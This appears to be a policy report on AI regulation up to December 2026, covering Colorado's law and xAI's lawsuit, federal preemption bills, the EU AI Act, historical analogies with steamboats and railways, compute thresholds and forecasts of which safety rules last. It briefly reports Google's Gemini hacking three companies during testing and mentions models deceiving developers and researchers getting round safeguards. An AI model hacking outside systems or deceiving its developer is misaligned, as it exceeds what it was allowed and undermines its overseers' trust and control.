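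Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to revise the law on the day he signed it. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators delayed it to 30 June 2026 in a special session in August 2025. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law unconstitutionally forced developers to build the state's views into their products. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

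McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* describes a federal magistrate judge's order of 27 April, in xAI's case, that stopped Colorado from enforcing its earlier AI law. According to the legal site LexBlog, the state's attorney general had agreed to the order because legislators were already rewriting the law. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

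Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), it drops the duty of care against discrimination for both developers and users. Companies must instead document automated tools that materially influence important decisions and give the people affected certain information and rights. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists impact assessments and risk-management programmes among the dropped requirements. The privacy group EPIC objects that many industries are exempt and that people cannot sue companies over violations of their rights. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

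It is hard to tell how much the federal lawsuit mattered. Colorado had already delayed the law once, and its governor had wanted changes from the beginning, so legislators would probably have narrowed it anyway. The lawsuit and the June deadline may have made them move faster.

### Attempts to override the states

Technology companies and the Trump administration have argued that 50 sets of state rules would slow American developers. Congress can settle the matter by preempting state laws, but it has not yet agreed on how to do so.

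In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. EPIC notes that 40 state attorneys general opposed the idea, though Polis supported it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed to get the ban into the annual defence bill.

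President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told other agencies to consider withholding some broadband grants from states whose laws the administration found too onerous. The task force carried out the government's intervention in Colorado. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's law took effect on schedule three weeks after the order.

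The next attempt combined preemption with safety rules. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require independent audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. In return, Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That wording would probably suspend the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Colorado's rules on automated decisions look less likely to be suspended than the Tech Times headline suggests, because they mainly concern how companies use AI.

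The bill had opponents on both sides of the safety debate. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complains that it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Yet its two federal audits a year would have been a stricter requirement than any state had enacted by then.

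Senators were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 11 September on talks between Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and senior Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most capable models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they had not published a text.

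The duty of care resembles the one in SB 1047. The power to block a release goes further than any state law and is closer to nuclear reactor licensing.

Federal law can override state law by setting a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling stops states from adding stricter rules, as the 1966 car safety law mostly did, while a floor allows them. The June draft would have imposed a ceiling for three years. In late November, House members were reportedly working on plans that would preserve stronger state laws, making the federal rules a floor. Developers would gain less from a floor, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

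None of these proposals had passed by early December, and like the liability bills, they will lapse if not passed by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith et al. (2026) expect the mixture of state laws to continue but think a federal standard and tougher oversight are now more likely. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats who want a strong federal law need either his signature or many Republican votes. Republicans will need Democratic votes to pass any law that preempts state AI laws.

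### What the main players want

Some of the strongest calls for regulation come from the companies it would bind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported his earlier call for a slowdown in September.

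David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article of December 2026. The charge is that large companies favour rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. There are precedents, such as the carmakers who came to support a national standard in 1966. But the charge is weaker here because Amodei's proposals are aimed at the frontier laboratories, including his own, rather than at start-ups, and the American laws put their heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million.

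Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, by contrast, introduced a bill in September that would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that these traits would cover models people already use. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A ban would be much harder to pass than Amodei's plan, because it would take away products that more than a billion people might otherwise keep using and improving.

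Trump has given mixed signals on AI regulation. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November he told reporters, according to Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A light federal law that overrides the states would be consistent with these remarks, but they make it harder to imagine him approving the Senate's proposed power to block a model.

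Britain has no general AI safety statute. A parliamentary committee requested a domestic bill in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has put international agreement first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). He wants countries to agree on principles, including that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to pursue them when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Such an agreement would not bind any developer until governments turned it into law.

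### The tally

Legislators have enacted the nine sets of AI rules discussed here, counting the EU Act's main sets of duties separately. They have delayed three, narrowed three, repealed one, strengthened one and left three largely unchanged. These add up to eleven because the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's rules each fall into two of these groups.

| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 | Main change since legislators first passed it |
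|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August 2026 | None |
| EU: high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 and August 2028 | Delayed and narrowed |
| EU: banned practices | In force | Strengthened by two new bans |
| EU: staff understanding of AI | In force | Narrowed |
| EU: marking AI-generated content | In force | Delayed four months for existing systems |
| Colorado: AI in important decisions | Replacement starts January 2027 | Delayed, then repealed and replaced by a narrower law |
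| California: frontier models | In force since January 2026 | None |
| New York: frontier models | Starts January 2027 | Narrowed at signing |
| Illinois: frontier models | Starts January 2027, audits in 2028 | None |

The result depends on how one counts. If the AI Act counts as one law, there are five laws, and two of them, California's and Illinois's, have had no major change, though Illinois's has not taken effect yet. The table also leaves out SB 1047 because it was vetoed and never became law. If that veto counted as a defeat, one frontier rule would have been defeated, one narrowed and three left intact.

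## How far can AI be compared with railways, aircraft, radio and cars?

Legislators have passed all nine sets of AI rules since 2024, too recently to show how such rules usually fare. Writers on AI policy therefore compare AI with older technologies, and they draw conflicting lessons partly because they choose different technologies.

### Can the courts manage alone?

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that general rules on negligence, fraud and defamation already cover most of what AI does. Defamation is his best example. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No person wrote that sentence, but defamation law has never depended on who wrote the words. In 1983 a Georgia court treated a misprint as libel after a telephone directory turned a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", into "Get it in rear". On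 this reasoning, an AI company is liable if a design defect caused the falsehood, or if the company learns of it and keeps publishing it.

Dickinson thinks statutes about particular technologies age badly. Congress passed its main anti-hacking law in the 1980s, when few people used computers. Once computers were common in offices, prosecutors could argue that a worker who broke the employer's computer policy had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons. Such statutes can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. When Mississippi required social networks to check their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

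His main historical examples are the printing press, popular entertainment and the lift. The first two alarmed people mostly because of the ideas they spread, so it is unsurprising that many of the fears look foolish now. Boilers and railway couplings, by contrast, killed and maimed thousands of people. Negligence law applied to both, but coupling injuries fell sharply only when a statute set a deadline for better equipment. Judges can also be overwhelmed. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recounts how Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 because courts and legislatures could not handle railway rates quickly or expertly enough.

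General law also leaves open who should bear the loss when nobody can prove what went wrong. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that was never there, the cause may lie in the code, the training data or both. Dickinson lists several ways judges could respond. They could presume carelessness, as they sometimes do when an accident would not normally happen without carelessness. In 2013 a judge let claims against Toyota over sudden acceleration go ahead although the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise software bug. Judges could also impose strict liability, or leave the loss with victims and expect them to insure. British farmers and railways fought over the same choice for decades, so saying that the old law is sufficient does not settle who should bear the loss.

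*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that lawsuits are appropriate for many AI harms but argues that they work worst for frontier model development. Under a bill like California's SB 1047, juries would have had to decide how much care a developer owed to strangers harmed by its customers.

### Better statutes, or temporary ones?

The steamboat laws suggest that legislators should write better statutes rather than none. Congress needed three Acts to get from a vague duty of safety to detailed standards and a central service. SB 1047 would likewise have left much of the technical detail to a new state board.

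But deaths fell after the 1852 Act, almost two decades before the central service existed, so clear rules and salaried inspectors may matter more than a central agency. Expert agencies are also less secure since June 2026, when, according to Caputo, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could no longer protect their heads from dismissal by the president. A federal AI regulator could therefore change course with each election. It might also be slow. The government recently took three years to change one number in its limit on fine-particle pollution, and had to process 700,000 public comments.

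Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, would rather rely on the courts, but suggest ways to limit the damage if legislators insist on acting. These include sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and sunrise clauses, which delay a law until officials can enforce it. They also want each law to require a later review of whether it worked. They point to a California fire-safety rule for furniture that became the national standard in practice and spread potentially toxic flame retardants across the country.

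A sunrise clause gives power to whoever controls the condition that brings the rules into force. If the EU had tied its rules for high-risk AI to the completion of technical standards, as the Commission proposed, the slow-moving standards bodies would have decided when the rules began.

A sunset clause favours whichever side is still organised when the law expires. Congress has repeatedly renewed the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, and reactor owners have good reason to ask for renewal. The people a safety rule protects may have stopped paying attention by the time it expires. If a rule expires every five years and has a 70 per cent chance of renewal each time, it has only a 24 per cent chance of lasting beyond year 20. Those odds would be welcome for a bad rule, but they apply equally to a good one. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will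 often adopt such clauses, because visible action wins more votes than patience.

The comparisons are more persuasive about numerical thresholds. Several bills define the models they cover partly by the computing power used in training, and more models pass any fixed level each year. A threshold in dollars has the opposite problem, because a given model can drop below it as training costs fall. If those costs halve every two years, a model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 would cost $75 million in 2026. It would then not be covered by SB 1047, which required a model to pass both a computing threshold and a cost threshold.

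### Should the law regulate effects instead of the technology?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *History's message about regulating AI* (Brookings) that regulators should focus on a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. He writes that governments did not regulate railway tracks and switches but "the effects of their usage, such as rates and worker safety". He would first ask which kind of AI a proposed rule covers, since weapons, hiring and privacy raise different problems.

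American law protected railway workers and steamboat passengers by regulating couplers, brakes and boilers directly, which does not fit this principle very well. A more accurate lesson is that a rule ages better if it describes what the equipment must achieve, as the coupler law did.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues object that regulating one use at a time treats symptoms. Legislators then follow whatever has caught the public's attention. The first laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, covered pornography and political video, although fake text might be more useful to propagandists. A model may also cause harm before it has any users, for example by breaking into an outside computer system during testing.

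Wheeler wrote when it seemed reasonable to assume that human-like AI was not close, and that assumption has not lasted. But he already accepted that lawmakers would not have as long to adjust to AI as they had with the spindle, a basic machine of the Industrial Revolution that took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe.

### The trouble with first cases

*History Lessons for a General Theory of Law and Technology* (Mandel, 2007) offers three cautions. Old legal categories may not fit a new technology, judges should not be swayed by how impressive it is, and nobody can foresee what kinds of dispute it will cause. The piano-roll case illustrates the first, since the Supreme Court's idea of a copy did not fit music that only a machine could read. The Third Circuit seems to have followed the second when it called the dispute between Westlaw and Ross an ordinary copyright case.

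The cautions are sensible but hard to apply in advance, because they can point in opposite directions. A judge who applies copyright law to AI in the usual way may be avoiding being dazzled by the technology, or may be forcing the case into an outdated category. Mandel accepts that history cannot provide a complete guide.

Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, makes a more testable argument, based on cars, aircraft, radio, television and Tasers. The first cases about a technology may be unusual, yet the rules they produce can last surprisingly long. Lawsuits can also be rare for years because injured people and their lawyers do not know whether they can win.

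American copyright law may be repeating this pattern. The first appeal ruling on AI training concerned Ross's legal search tool, but later judges will cite it in disputes about chatbots. In injury law, by contrast, the Garcia case ended in a settlement, so no appeal court has decided whether a chatbot is a product.

Legislatures can replace a bad early rule, but railway fire victims waited decades for even a partial correction. Graham's point is a reason to be less confident than Dickinson that courts adapt gradually, because an early mistake can shape many later cases before anyone corrects it.

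### Harm that nobody can undo

Railway and car law changed after thousands of separate accidents, and when one rule failed, people could write another. An AI disaster that killed much of a population, or permanently removed human control, might leave no chance to write a better rule.

Liability also gives weak protection against a loss far larger than the value of the company that causes it. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $500 million a year to remove the danger, when spending up to 200 times as much would be worthwhile for everyone else.

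Several proposals aim to close this gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours using insurers because insurance is a mature industry with experienced firms. An insurer can inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But insurers can also refuse to cover a risk, as they did with most of the damage an early nuclear plant might have caused.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) suggests that courts use punitive damages in ordinary cases to charge a company for the uninsurable disaster its conduct might have caused. If a certain kind of carelessness led to 100 small accidents for every $1 trillion disaster, each small accident would carry an extra $10 billion in damages. If it led to 1,000, the extra damages would be $1 billion, and a court would have little evidence for choosing between the two figures. LawAI calls measuring such risks a formidable challenge.

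These difficulties are a reason to have safety rules as well as lawsuits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that regulation has to supplement tort law, since a lawsuit comes after the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that rules made in advance cannot anticipate everything, so victims also need a reliable route to compensation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites how much safer flying became as the rules tightened, which seems to support early regulation. But those rules developed through many crashes that investigators could study.

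The need for early rules does not make them politically secure. In Gifford's model, frequent and severe injuries push the law towards easier compensation. A disaster that has not happened has injured no one, so safety rules against it are more likely to give way until something frightening occurs. There have been warnings, such as Google's disclosure that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May 2026, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. That is alarming, but it did not cause deaths on the scale of the *Moselle* explosion, after which Cincinnati had to bury 150 people.

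### Models change faster than cases finish

American courts took decades to settle whether landowners could claim compensation for low flights over their land, but a leading AI company may replace its best model within months. If it does so every four months, it will replace that model nine times while regulators spend three years writing a regulation.

The rapid replacement of AI models weakens older rights relatively little, because copyright and product liability do not depend on which version of a model is involved. A plaintiff can still win a case about a withdrawn model, and the ruling will usually apply to its replacement. However, the remedy may come too late to help a small company or a grieving family.

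AI's rapid change is a particular problem for safety rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that it makes audits before release difficult because what they must assess keeps changing, and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. A rule can therefore remain in force but stop covering the concerns it was written to address.

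Delay is also risky. Skladany warns in *Adaptive AI Laws* that waiting too long lets harm spread and creates newly rich owners who can influence later rules. By the time American cities wrote their main traffic codes, for example, the car industry could pay for campaigns and millions of voters drove.

### Who can go to court?

Landowners could defend the air above their property because the law already recognised them as owners. The Swetlands in Ohio could sue almost as soon as they learned of the airport planned across the road. Authors and neighbours of a data centre can also sue to protect their rights.

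A person who might die in an AI disaster ten years from now has no comparable claim. Courts sometimes act to prevent a threatened injury, but they usually want evidence that it is imminent and would affect the person suing. Each person's risk may also be too small to justify a lawsuit, even if the total risk is enormous.

Once AI is in wide use, people also cannot protect themselves from its effects on society by refusing to use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) contrasts AI with seat belts, which greatly reduce the wearer's own risk.

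Safety rules are more likely to give way than older rights because a legislature can repeal a rule against catastrophic risk without taking anyone's property or owing compensation. The Causbys, by contrast, could seek compensation for the loss of their chicken farm.

### Many uses under one name

Locomotives burned crops in much the same way wherever they ran, so a single decision on statutory authority could affect farmers across the country. But AI companies face claims from authors over copying, from parents over chatbots and from towns over data centres, and no single court ruling could defeat them all.

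That variety protects older rights and makes sweeping legislation harder to pass. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have affected so many subjects at once that almost every state had something to object to.

The breadth of AI makes safety rules about particular uses more likely to give way, and probably makes rules about frontier models less likely to. A rule about hiring software affects thousands of employers in many industries, and each has a reason to ask for an exemption. A rule about frontier models affects only a handful of developers, who are rich but have fewer allies whose daily business the rule disrupts.

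### Companies that ask for rules

Several leading developers have called for regulation, much as employers came to accept workers' compensation and carmakers came to accept national standards.

*Law Proofing the Future* warns that companies that help write a rule can shape it to suit themselves. California passed its 2018 privacy law in a hurry because a wealthy property developer was funding a ballot measure that would have been stricter and harder to amend. Lobbyists supplied some of the law's language and softened its requirements. Even Dickinson accepts that the law expanded people's rights.

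Industry support makes a rule less likely to disappear but more likely to be weak from the start. That support also depends on what companies expect to happen without the rule. Developers have more reason to accept a federal rule while they face state laws and lawsuits. If Congress removed those pressures first, some of that support would probably disappear.

### Competition with other countries

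AI developers have more choice over where they work than railway companies did, since a British railway could not avoid British law by moving its line to France. After the Getty ruling, a company can train an image generator abroad and bring it into Britain, unless an appeal court disagrees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that building codes and seat-belt laws are easier to apply because buildings and cars stay within a territory.

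Opponents of AI regulation can also cite rivalry with China, an argument that railway companies rarely had. LawAI calls this the "perennial objection" to an American pause in AI research, and its answer is a deal with China on the pace of development. Such a deal would weaken the objection, but each government would need some way to check that the other was complying.

Competition between countries makes rules that slow training or delay a release more likely to give way. It puts much less pressure on rules that apply to any product sold in a market, because foreign developers have to meet them too. The EU's new product liability rules, for example, apply to an American chatbot sold in Germany as well as to a German one.

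## Which AI safety rules are likely to last?

An AI safety rule can stop working without anyone repealing it. Legislators can delay it, officials can ignore it, and the models it was meant for can fall outside its definitions. Definitions matter especially for frontier models, because most rules for them apply only above some level of computing power, cost or revenue.

### How a threshold goes out of date

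SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, points out that these two conditions were roughly equivalent in 2024 but soon would not be. It cites a projection in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, that assumes the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Under that assumption, training with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in early 2024 and about $30 million in 2029.

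On that assumption, the cost in millions of dollars after *t* years is 155 × 2^(−*t*/2.1). It falls to 100 after about 1.3 years, around the middle of 2025. From then on, SB 1047 would not have covered a model trained with just the bill's threshold amount of computing. The bill's compulsory outside audits would have started in January 2026, about six months after it stopped covering such a model.

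The table shows the smallest training run the law would cover in each year, assuming that cost rises in proportion to operations.

| Year | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Smallest run covered if both conditions apply | Smallest run covered if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | $111 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | $80 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
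| 2027 | $58 million | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2029 | $30 million | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

Even with both conditions required, the law would still have covered the leading companies, because their spending rises faster than computing gets cheaper. CNAS projected that a leading model would cost $1.2 billion to train in 2027 even if that growth slowed. But the law would have stopped covering companies a few years behind the leaders.

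If meeting either condition were enough, every model above 10²⁶ operations would stay covered, but the number of covered models would keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. A law written for a handful of companies would cover many more, and each company would have a reason to lobby for a higher threshold.

Prices may have fallen faster than CNAS assumed. The law review note cites a report that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10²⁶ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. But SB 1047 would have counted cost at average cloud prices, and large developers often pay less.

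From 2027 the bill would have let a state agency change the computing figure, but the dollar figure could change only with inflation, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). If the agency had wanted to cover runs of 10²⁶ operations again in 2029, lowering the computing figure would not have helped, because those runs would cost only $30 million, too little to meet the dollar condition. Raising the computing figure to 10²⁷ would have exempted every run costing less than about $300 million. The agency could therefore narrow the law but not widen it. With control of both figures, it could have cut the dollar condition to $25 million to cover the 10²⁶ runs, although an agency less sympathetic to the law could have used the same power to exempt almost everyone.

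California's SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ figure and drops the cost condition, but imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. An earlier draft let the attorney general update the definitions, but the final law only requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to legislators each year.

None of these versions accounts for better training methods, which let developers match an older model with less computing power. CNAS projected that by 2028 a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that performs as well as one trained with 10²⁶ in 2024. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* assumes slower progress, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, which would still cut the computing power needed to an eighth in four years. Legislators removed a clause from SB 1047 that would have covered models expected to perform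 as well as those above the threshold.

CNAS also gives a reason to leave the threshold unchanged. It expected the leading models of the late 2020s to use about 10²⁸ operations, and training methods to need roughly another five years to produce equally capable models with 10²⁶. An unchanged threshold would still cover those more dangerous models once they could be trained with less computation. But developers could dispute which operations count, since *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) finds no standard way of counting them.

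### Forecasts by type of rule

The percentages below are judgements based on a small number of historical cases. Each is for five years after a rule takes effect. For rules not yet enacted, the percentages are conditional on enactment. A state rule counts as surviving if a similar federal rule replaces it. A rule counts as effective if officials enforce it and it still covers the leading developers.

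| Type of rule | Closest precedent | Still law | Still effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Environmental impact statements | 90% | 45% |
| Incident reporting | Car defect notices | 90% | 50% |
| Outside testing | Steamboat inspection | 75% | 45% |
| Power to block a release | Drug approval | 70% | 35% |
| Power to block a training run | Reactor licences | 55% | 20% |
| Liability for harm | Car makers' liability | 85% | 65% |
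| General ban or pause | Europe's freeze on modified crops | 35% | 25% |

American agencies have had to publish environmental impact statements for major projects since 1970. Dickinson and Frazier put the average cost at $250,000 to $2 million and complain that the requirement persists although nobody knows much about its benefits. If publishing a safety framework cost $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4 per cent of its revenue on it. Developers therefore have little reason to seek repeal, and Anthropic supported SB 53. But opponents of a road or dam can sue over a poor environmental statement, whereas SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general. A company must follow its framework but can rewrite it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A fine for breaking a published commitment would suggest that the 45 per cent estimate is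 too low. A federal law that overrode state laws without imposing a similar duty would undermine the 90 per cent estimate.

Rules requiring AI incident reports seem likely to last. The reports cost little to write, though the problems they reveal can be expensive. US law has required carmakers to tell owners about defects since 1966. Emergency officials and safety researchers would probably defend AI incident reporting because they need the information.

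The definition of an incident is the weak point. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments limited some categories to events that cause actual harm. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model hacked three companies during testing, as Google's Gemini did, its developer would probably not have to report the hacks unless someone was hurt, the damage exceeded $1 billion or the model had deceived its developer. California must publish anonymised summaries from January 2027. If they contain almost nothing in a year when newspapers report several serious incidents, the 50 per cent forecast is too high.

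Auditors would have a reason to defend outside testing because they earn fees from it, but those fees could also weaken the testing. In Illinois the developer will choose and pay its auditor, much as captains under the 1838 steamboat law could look for a lenient inspector. The auditor will also mostly check whether the company followed its own framework, so a weak framework can pass. Nuclear regulators avoid some of these problems by stationing their own inspectors at each plant. Nobody has a reliable price for auditing a frontier developer, but the think tank IFP wants Congress to give the federal centre for AI standards at least $84 million a year. Outside testing would look more likely to last if an auditor publicly failed a leading company, and less likely if Illinois delayed its first audits, due in 2028. California dropped audits from SB 53 before passing it.

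Since 1938 American drug companies have had to prove that a new drug is safe before selling it. Officials cannot easily weaken such a rule by neglecting it, because no new drug can be sold until they act. Under the Senate proposal that Stan describes, however, the government could block a release, so a model would presumably go on sale if officials did nothing. A president who disliked this power could choose not to use it. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary federal review and ruled out compulsory licensing. But Mills also reports that the Commerce Department that month required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Officials can therefore restrict some models under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

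Security agencies would probably defend a power to block releases, and so might companies that had already won approval. Other developers would have a strong reason to fight it. If a new model could earn $500 million a month, a 90-day wait would cost its developer $1.5 billion, or 500 times the maximum fine for a repeat violation in Illinois. The power to stop a training run is even more vulnerable, because training is harder to observe and rivalry with China is a more obvious objection. A verified agreement with China would justify raising both forecasts. If the government let a company release a model that its own testers considered unsafe, the forecast of 35 per cent would be too high.

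Unlike the other rules, liability for harm lets injured people sue without waiting for an official, and their lawyers usually take a share of what they win. Car makers' liability survived the limits that legislatures later put on product claims. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make AI developers easier to sue. The cost to developers is hard to predict because it depends on a few large verdicts. Caps on damages, immunity for professional tools and compulsory private arbitration could all reduce liability while leaving the right to sue in place. The 65 per cent estimate would be too high if Congress capped liability as it did for nuclear accidents, or if an appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects whatever a chatbot writes.

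A general pause would cost developers the most and would have the least organised support. Europe's freeze on modified crops lasted about six years, but farmers had other seed and shoppers hardly noticed. People who use AI every day would notice if it stopped improving. A successful pause would also look unnecessary, because there would be no visible disaster. Developers could weaken it by training models just below the legal limit or by moving abroad. The 35 per cent estimate would be too low if China and the leading American laboratories all accepted a pause with inspections.

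A narrow ban on something nobody sells yet would probably have a better chance of lasting, perhaps 65 per cent, because the ban on supersonic flight was of this kind and lasted for decades. Skladany suggests deciding now when to forbid AI systems from both designing biological agents and making them in a laboratory without human scientists. Such a ban could plausibly last, but legislators would have to act before a profitable industry depended on these systems.

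### Which design features help?

Advocates of durable rules often want an expert agency. The steamboat laws worked better with salaried inspectors, and someone has to keep technical definitions up to date. But an agency can lose its staff or funding, or become timid, as the car safety regulator did.

Rules also last when companies have invested in obeying them, as the railways did when they converted their cars to automatic couplers. A safety framework involves much less investment, and a company could quickly stop publishing one without rebuilding anything. Dismantling a large testing department would be harder because people would lose their jobs.

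Companies may accept a rule because legislators have already removed the expensive parts. Before SB 53 passed, amendments raised the revenue threshold for its main duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The 90 per cent forecasts for frameworks and incident reports partly reflect these changes, since rules that require little of companies tend to survive.

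The power to update a rule helps only if whoever holds it wants the rule to work. Skladany would make rules depend less on that person by writing triggers and sliding scales into the law, so that stricter duties apply automatically as models become more capable. Even a simple version, such as a limit that rose with prices, would have helped the farmers whose £100 limit lost value for years. But capability is harder to index than prices, and developers would have a reason to dispute whether a model had reached the trigger.

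Employers accepted workers' compensation because it gave them something in return, protection from ruinous verdicts. Governments are unlikely to pay an AI developer for months of lost sales, but they can offer a single national rule instead. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with cosponsors including Trahan, does roughly that. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's audits, incident reports and duties that vary with the developer's size. However, Congress could grant the single national rule permanently and later weaken the duties.

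When countries adopt matching rules, the argument that one country is handicapping its own industry is weaker, and a company can prepare one set of documents. But matching rules are slower to correct. The American aviation regulator chose not to wait for an international limit on sonic booms. For AI, matching would help most with blocking powers and pauses, the rules that competition threatens most.

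### Sunset clauses

Dickinson and Frazier favour sunset clauses for AI laws. They argue that without one, even a bad statute survives through inertia, because the people who administer it and comply with it come to depend on it, whereas an expiry date would make supporters produce evidence that the law works. The argument is reasonable, but they offer no data showing that expiring laws turn out better.

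The history of the nuclear liability law gives some support for renewal deadlines. When Congress renewed the law in 1975, it began to shift the cost of accident cover from the government to reactor owners, a change it might never have made without a deadline.

Other laws have expired for reasons that had little to do with evidence. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004, when its opponents were better organised than its supporters. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had broad support, but it lapsed in October 2025 during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it that November only for a short term. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the June draft of the AI bill would have renewed the 2015 law until 2035.

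That draft also set its ban on state AI laws to expire after three years. This would protect safety rules, because states could then enforce their laws again unless developers persuaded Congress to extend the ban. Expiry dates therefore suit exemptions and liability caps, whose beneficiaries are organised enough to ask for renewal. For a safety rule, a compulsory review that leaves the rule in force would keep most of the benefit of an expiry date, with less risk that the rule lapses.

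### Do disasters produce lasting rules?

There is good evidence that disasters help laws pass. Congress passed the 1852 steamboat act 33 days after the *Henry Clay* burned. The 1938 drug law came a year after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and its requirement to prove drugs safe still applies.

But disasters do not reliably produce good or quick laws. The Act that followed the *Moselle* explosion made no measurable difference, and Congress took six years to respond to the far deadlier *Sultana* explosion. The coupler law and the car safety law of 1966 passed without any single great disaster. People also tend to remember the disasters that led to laws and forget the others, which makes the connection look stronger than it is.

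The 1852 Act was too long and technical for anyone to have written it from scratch in 33 days, so the fire probably helped pass a bill that was largely ready. If so, a disaster mostly determines when legislators act, and how long the law lasts depends more on the drafts available at the time.

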